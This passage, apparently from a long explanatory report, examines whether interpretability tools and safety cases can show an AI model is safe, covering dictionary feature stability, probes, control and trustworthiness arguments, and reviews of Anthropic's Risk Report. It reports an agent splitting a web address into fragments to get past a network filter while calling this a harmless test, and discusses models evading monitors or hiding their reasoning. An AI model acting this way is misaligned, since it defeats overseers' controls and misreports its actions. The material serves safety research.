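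A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the list of features is complete either. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their test on artificial data with all 3,200 known features equally common. Three of the four dictionary designs captured about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three closely matched only 3. The fourth design recovered 99.9 percent of the features. An auditor has no list of true features for a real model, so they couldn't tell which case applied.

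The artificial features also fired independently of one another, which makes them easier to recover than real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, explains that if two features always occur together in the data, training a dictionary to reproduce activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose one feature represents a software company's name, another makes the model recommend its products, and the two always fire together in the dictionary's training text. The dictionary could combine them into one feature, and an auditor who read the combined feature's exemplars might label it with the company's name. If the recommending feature later fired alone, the list would have no entry for it.

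### Several lists can fit equally well

Korznikov and colleagues also tested real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. They compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted dictionaries nearly matched the ordinary ones on interpretability and on other measures. One test measures whether changing features can make a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

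The restricted dictionaries could still learn a good deal in training, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have one of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one design captured 58 percent of the variance, compared with 79 percent for the restricted version and 85 percent for the ordinary one. They present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of dictionaries in general. An auditor can't conclude from a good score on those tests that the listed features are the ones the model uses.

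Two dictionaries with identical directions can even disagree about which features fired. Take an activation with only two numbers, (1.4, 1.4), and a dictionary with four directions:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.6, 0.8), d = (0.8, 0.6)

Then

1.4a + 1.4b = (1.4, 1.4) = c + d

Both descriptions use two features and leave no error, but a and b fired according to one, and c and d according to the other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, there is a second way of computing feature strengths that uses the same directions and meets the same limits on error and the number of active features, but activates different features on some inputs. An auditor's report that feature a never fired in a month of use could therefore be true under one method and false under the other.

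### Does the list survive retraining?

Paulo and Belrose found that training a dictionary again from a different random starting point may produce a substantially different list of features, which suggests that a dictionary may not be an inventory of the model. Later studies show how much the overlap between lists depends on the dictionary's settings.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Pythia-70m, a language model with only about 70 million parameters. For each setting, they trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features on a billion tokens, changing only the starting point. They called a feature stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

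| Features allowed to fire at once | Features that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most features in the last row rarely or never fired, but this explains only part of the drop, because only 16 percent of those that fired often enough were stable. Even the better figures may be too high, since all the dictionaries were trained on the text in the same order.

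Lim and colleagues also found that an auditor may be able to identify stable features without training several dictionaries. They predicted stability from six measurements of a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. The most predictive measurement was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbors. Features with close neighbors recurred most often, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to. The method worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models, but its score fell to 77 percent on GPT-2, and all of these models are small.

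Gerasimov and colleagues report that in GPT-2 the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of other runs, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. They also pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reproduced activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. An auditor could use this method to get a more consistent list of features, but it removes those that seldom recur. These also tend to fire least often, and a rare hazard could be among them.

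The choice of threshold can strongly affect which features count as recovered. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, a study limited to toy models and artificial dictionaries, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) counted a known feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary was close enough to it. Across three training runs, 55 percent of the features changed between recovered and not recovered, although average closeness changed by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small shift can flip the verdict on a feature near the cutoff. A dictionary could therefore recover 80 percent of features in every run, but not the same ones each time.

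Tajfar and Tajfar also proved conditions, called certificates, under which a recovered feature must stay recovered if the dictionary changes by a given amount. The certificates were never wrong in their tests. But they worked only for small changes, and gave no useful guarantee for any feature between separate training runs or even between two stages of the same run.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a more optimistic theory. It describes a network's activations in terms of basic, or atomic, features and predicts that features in small dictionaries will persist in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different data will overlap. It also gives conditions under which a dictionary that is too small and only approximately right still recovers some atomic features. Stable features in real models are consistent with this theory. But recovering only some of the atomic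 features is not enough for an audit, because the hazard may be among those the dictionary misses.

### When two states give the same reading

Better dictionaries could reduce these problems, but a more basic limit applies to any tool that reads only part of a model's internal state. Here a probe means any method that turns the network's activation into a reading. If two inputs give different readings, their activations must differ. But Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that identical readings do not show that the activations are the same, because the probe may have merged two different states.

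A probe that reads only the first number of an activation gives 2 for both (2, 0) and (2, 5). A dictionary feature loses information in a similar way, because it is "not firing" whether its weighted sum is −0.5 or −3.

An auditor who reads every feature in the dictionary can still miss a difference that affects safety. Two activations can have the same strength for every feature and differ only in their reconstruction error. The auditor would see identical lists, but the later layers would receive different activations, and the model might write a safe program in one case and an insecure one in the other. Including the error would recover the difference, but the auditor would then have to examine the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to break into features.

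According to Mahran, a probe can show that a distinction is absent from a representation only where the probe loses no information from that representation. This doesn't mean that the lost differences are dangerous. Merging two states does no harm if the later layers treat them alike, but the auditor needs other evidence that the layers do so. Mahran also shows that adding a monitor lets the auditor distinguish more cases only if it separates two cases that all the existing monitors merge. A second dictionary that loses the same information as the first therefore adds nothing, even if it scores well.

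### Can anyone prove a negative?

Enumerative safety also assumes that features are the right things to list. In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the strong form of this assumption is probably false. The researcher accepted that networks represent many concepts as directions. However, the plan to check every feature requires everything that matters in the network's computation to be a direction that people can understand.

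The researcher gave the example of a program that repeats a step and keeps a counter. The counter is essential, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, so it is hard to understand from examples. Networks might use similar variables.

A network might also follow a rule without having a feature for it. A chess program could have features for the knight and the board, while the rule for how knights move exists only in the combined effect of many small computations. A list of the program's features would then leave out the rule. Similarly, a model could deceive people in certain situations without having a feature for the decision to deceive.

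Making the dictionary larger doesn't necessarily help. A model that stores three colors and three shapes separately needs six features, but a large dictionary might list nine colored shapes instead. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every example in its training data, and would reproduce those activations without explaining anything.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Shah's co-authors, used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In 2025, also writing in a personal capacity, he argued that it probably was not. One of his reasons was the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence of a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, it is hard to know whether they missed it. He asked whether they would have to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of a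 model.

One reply was that nobody has to prove a model contains no deceptive mechanism. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part, which would remove any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1 percent, even if no one had found it. The rebuilt model would only have to be good enough for useful work, such as automating research or supervising other AI systems.

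Current tools are far from this. Even in a small research model, Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder preserved the model's next-token prediction only half the time. Another participant in the discussion said that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny part of a model they tried to explain.

Nanda agreed with the reply in principle but doubted that researchers would really understand the part they kept. A model rebuilt from dictionary features can carry unexamined information in the exact strength of each feature, or in features that don't quite match their labels. He thought a stricter standard of understanding might fix this. Even then, he worried that the 99.9 percent would include a long list of rules of thumb that made sense individually but whose combined effects nobody could predict. He also thought there was a more than 0.1 percent chance that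 a superintelligent system could hide something harmful in a model that people believed they understood. His main doubt was whether anyone could understand a model that well, but he thought the approach might help if they could.

Rebuilding the model removes only what is not on the list. Feature 8141 is in the dictionary, and an auditor who correctly labeled it as a response to out-of-order dates would probably keep it. The rebuilt coding assistant would then omit the same security check.

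Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, in the hope that it catches some problems the others miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, agrees and describes the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as still largely untested.

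## What evidence have auditors proposed to require?

If nobody can certify every feature in a model as benign, auditors and developers need another standard for deciding when the model is safe enough to release. Most proposals use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in six British industries already write safety cases.

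### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the safety case method to advanced AI. The developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 percent. A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes the system must never cause, and divides it into subsystems, such as a language model together with the software that monitors its outputs. The developer then argues that no subsystem is likely to cause one of those outcomes, alone or in combination with the others.

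Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories, which differ in how well they would work for the coding assistant that contains feature 8141.

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. To test the claim, a red team (people who look for ways to make a system do harm) designs tasks that stand in for the harm, and the developer trains the model to attempt them. The argument would fail for the coding assistant, because any model that can write a network program can write one without a security check.

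A control argument claims that the developer's safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were trying to cause it. The coding assistant's safeguard could be software that rejects any network program without the check. If this software stopped programs written to evade it, it would very probably also stop programs that left out the check by accident.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it behaved well wherever evaluators could test it reliably and will keep behaving well. Clymer and colleagues warn about "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment. The change logs that make feature 8141 dangerous fit this description.

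A deference argument relies on AI advisors that judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers do. The developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisors.

Sampling alone can't support a threshold like 0.1 percent for a rare event. Suppose the coding assistant's developer wanted to show that the chance of even one hazardous firing of feature 8141 in a month was below 0.1 percent. At 200 billion tokens a day, the feature fires about 60 million times a month. By the rule of three, the developer would need n clean firings such that

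60 million × 3/n ≤ 0.001

This gives n = 180 billion, 3,000 times as many firings as the month would contain, or 250 years of the product's use. Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for worse outcomes, and an insecure program is not a catastrophe, so a developer could reasonably accept a higher probability here. For an actual catastrophe, the argument would need evidence other than a clean sample.

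### Where interpretability ranks

Clymer and colleagues rate 16 example arguments on three scales: whether a developer could make the argument soon, how much confidence it could give at best, and whether it would still work for much more powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three. The highest-rated overall are monitoring, externalized reasoning (having the model think in text that people can read) and testbeds (test systems built to resemble the real one). Interpretability appears as both a control argument and a trustworthiness argument, but it is not in the top group.

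Internal evidence would also matter for a trustworthiness argument they call "eliciting latent knowledge". Its premise is that a model internally represents whether its actions are safe, so a developer who could read that representation could check that it marks the actions as harmless. They expect this to require fundamental research advances.

Even with those advances, it would not catch feature 8141, because the model represents the missing check as being in place, and even a perfect reading of that representation would reproduce the mistake.

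### A safety case built on features

Under Roger Grosse's 2024 sketch for Anthropic, the developer would withdraw a model if its "features of high concern" fired more than a handful of times. To validate the method, two teams would run a planted-hazard test. One team, knowing the audit's methods, would train a model to misbehave in a particular context while evading the tests, and the other would try to catch it.

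The sketch also assumes that a model can't manipulate its own activations to avoid the monitored features unless training teaches it how. Grosse noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One reader proposed testing it by asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether more capable models do better. Grosse published the sketch alongside two others, based on control and on the model's incentives, and warned that none of the three fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

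Grosse's rule works only for features that should almost never fire, which are also the hardest to find. Feature 8141 fires about 23 times a second when the coding assistant is in use, so putting it on the watch list would force the developer to withdraw the product within the first second. The rule has no effect on features left off the list, and an auditor who had seen only timetables and parish registers would have no reason to include this one.

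### Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment

Anthropic made such an argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the models it had on July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One section considers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic claims that these models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment," meaning serious but unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of inputs.

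The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes the four arguments for this claim. The ratings in the table are Anthropic's.

| Argument | How likely Anthropic considers the misalignment on this evidence |
|---|---|
| Earlier models had similar training, and nobody observed severe misalignment in them | Unlikely |
| Researchers got such misalignment only by training for it, and it was not subtle | Somewhat unlikely |
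| A model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and badly only after release | Somewhat unlikely |
| An alignment assessment that Anthropic had stress-tested would probably have revealed it | Unlikely |

None of the four ratings is as strong as "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. This works best if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But each argument depends to some extent on Anthropic's separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.

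A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this dependence could matter. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20 percent chance that the model is misaligned, and each argument rests on a search that would expose two misaligned models in three. If the searches miss independently, one misaligned model in 81 passes all four, and four clean results lower the chance to about 0.3 percent. Now suppose one misaligned model in ten can hide from every search. The share that passes is then

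0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81 ≈ 0.11

and the chance of misalignment falls only to 2.7 percent, about nine times as high as before.

The post's author says the reasoning treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and finds many of the report's arguments "hand-wavy". The author considers the argument from deliberately misaligned models weak, but finds the conclusion reasonable given all four arguments together. Anthropic became less confident in the argument from misaligned models after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

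A hazard like feature 8141's, which appears only on particular inputs, is closer to what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. To catch this kind, the company relies partly on the likelihood that a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, some of them where Anthropic monitors. Detecting one would let staff respond.

This is a good argument for an auditor with an unlabeled feature, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the feature. If the coding assistant writes 1,000 insecure programs a day and a monitor has a 1 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all of them in a day is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The argument fails if the monitor can't recognize a missing security check, because it then catches none of them. It also gives little protection against a harm that has to happen only once, and Anthropic treats irreversible threats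 separately.

The report's conclusion still wouldn't show that feature 8141 is benign. The report considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging research, planting backdoors and copying itself out of the company, but not an accidental omission in a customer's deployment script. Anthropic also acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

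### What internal evidence contributed

Anthropic's February 2026 report had a subsection on "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside others on sabotage tests and model organisms. No heading in the August report's misalignment section mentions interpretability, and the four arguments in the table mostly concern training history and observed behavior. The alignment assessment could still draw on readings of the model's internals, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 did.

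The August report uses internal evidence to investigate one incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Anthropic asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public web page but barred it from the internet. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent split the page's address into fragments to get past the filter. Its written reasoning described this as a harmless test of the network connection. Anthropic concluded from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

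In this incident, the reading of the agent's internals agreed with its behavior, since splitting an address into fragments is hard to explain as a connection test. The reading helped show what the agent was doing in an incident the company already had reason to examine. Certifying a feature as benign is much harder, because the auditor has no incident to start from and needs to rule out every harmful use.

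The same news summary reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty about how its models behave in cybersecurity settings.

Auditors may soon have to rely more on internal evidence, because externalized reasoning, one of the highest-rated arguments in 2024, has become less dependable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from its older goal of fully explaining networks, toward tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Such tools already support the company's production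 monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

An auditor can't reasonably give internal evidence more weight than its developers do. At present, worrying internal evidence is a good reason to investigate, while reassuring evidence adds only a little to the rest of a safety case.

### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say it is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned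 the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in the argument but can't test the evidence behind it. This matters particularly for features. For example, the auditor's summary of feature 8141 would look reasonable, and only someone who could run the model on a disordered change log would see the problem.

METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the report, on the risk that AI automates AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden this disagreement about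 whether a safeguard should have been triggered.

### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the discussion about auditing safety cases is premature, mainly because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control and because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, also considers good results on alignment benchmarks hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

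Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk, test them in many ways and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers could then use that evidence to question the investigators' judgment. Competing companies could copy methods that work, and scientists could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. Some material would have to stay private. For instance, METR published its methods for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident but not its prompts or code.

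Cotra and Clymer's team disagree more about which work should come first than about whether it is valuable. A structured safety case makes a developer state its assumptions, even when the evidence for them is poor. Cotra worries that checking it will distract from producing better evidence. Cotra's approach has a practical advantage for an unlabeled feature. If the auditor of feature 8141 published the 1,000 test prompts, an engineer who writes deployment scripts might notice that none of them included a change log.

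*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the review of interpretability research, warns that behavioral safety measures can fail against a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, so testing outputs is not enough. But it also lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. It proposes judging interpretability claims on five dimensions and cites researchers who want such claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

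Auditors can help prevent false confidence by reporting coverage, the share of the model they examined. Suppose the auditor of the coding assistant has time for only 1,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 features, which is 1.5 percent coverage. If the auditor chose the features at random, would have recognized any hazard and found none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of the dictionary could still be hazardous, or about 200 features. If the auditor chose the features with the best labels, the result puts no limit on how many of the others are hazardous. The report should therefore state how many features the auditor examined and how the auditor chose them.

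### No standard for a single feature

The table compares these proposals with two others, enumerative safety and Šekrst and Geld's rule for claims in written descriptions.

| Proposal | What someone must show | How they check it | What happens to a feature nobody can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophe is less likely than a set threshold | Red teams and outside evaluators | No separate rule, since they assess subsystems |
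| Grosse's sketch | Features of high concern fire at most a handful of times | Teams plant hazards and try to evade the tests | It never reaches the watch list |
| Enumerative safety | Every feature is harmless | Nobody has a reliable test that the list is complete | It makes the model unsafe under the strictest version |
| Šekrst and Geld | A description predicts what an intervention does | Auditors edit the description and steer the model | Claims about its function remain hypotheses |
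| Anthropic | Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment assessments and outside review | No separate rule |
| Cotra | Conclusions follow from published evidence | Other scientists examine the evidence | No separate rule |

None of these proposals sets a standard for clearing a single unlabeled feature. The strictest version of enumerative safety comes closest, because it at least defines what an unexplained feature implies for the model. But it doesn't specify how much sampling, ablation or steering would be enough to clear the feature. Šekrst and Geld's rule limits what an auditor can claim about a feature's function, but it doesn't settle whether the model may be released.

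Safety cases are about what a whole system does, so a developer may never have to show that a particular feature is benign. If a control argument relies on software that rejects insecure programs, for example, the auditor mainly attacks that software. The feature's status matters when the developer's argument depends on it, as when the developer claims that the model has no internal mechanism for leaving out security checks.

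Clymer and colleagues make two recommendations that would help in that situation. They want evaluators to review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. For feature 8141, the risk case's author would have to argue that a feature that fires on tables could cause an insecure program, and so would have a reason to look for tables that programmers use, such as change logs. They also want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke certification if new evidence undermines it. A single insecure program traced to a disordered change log would be such evidence.
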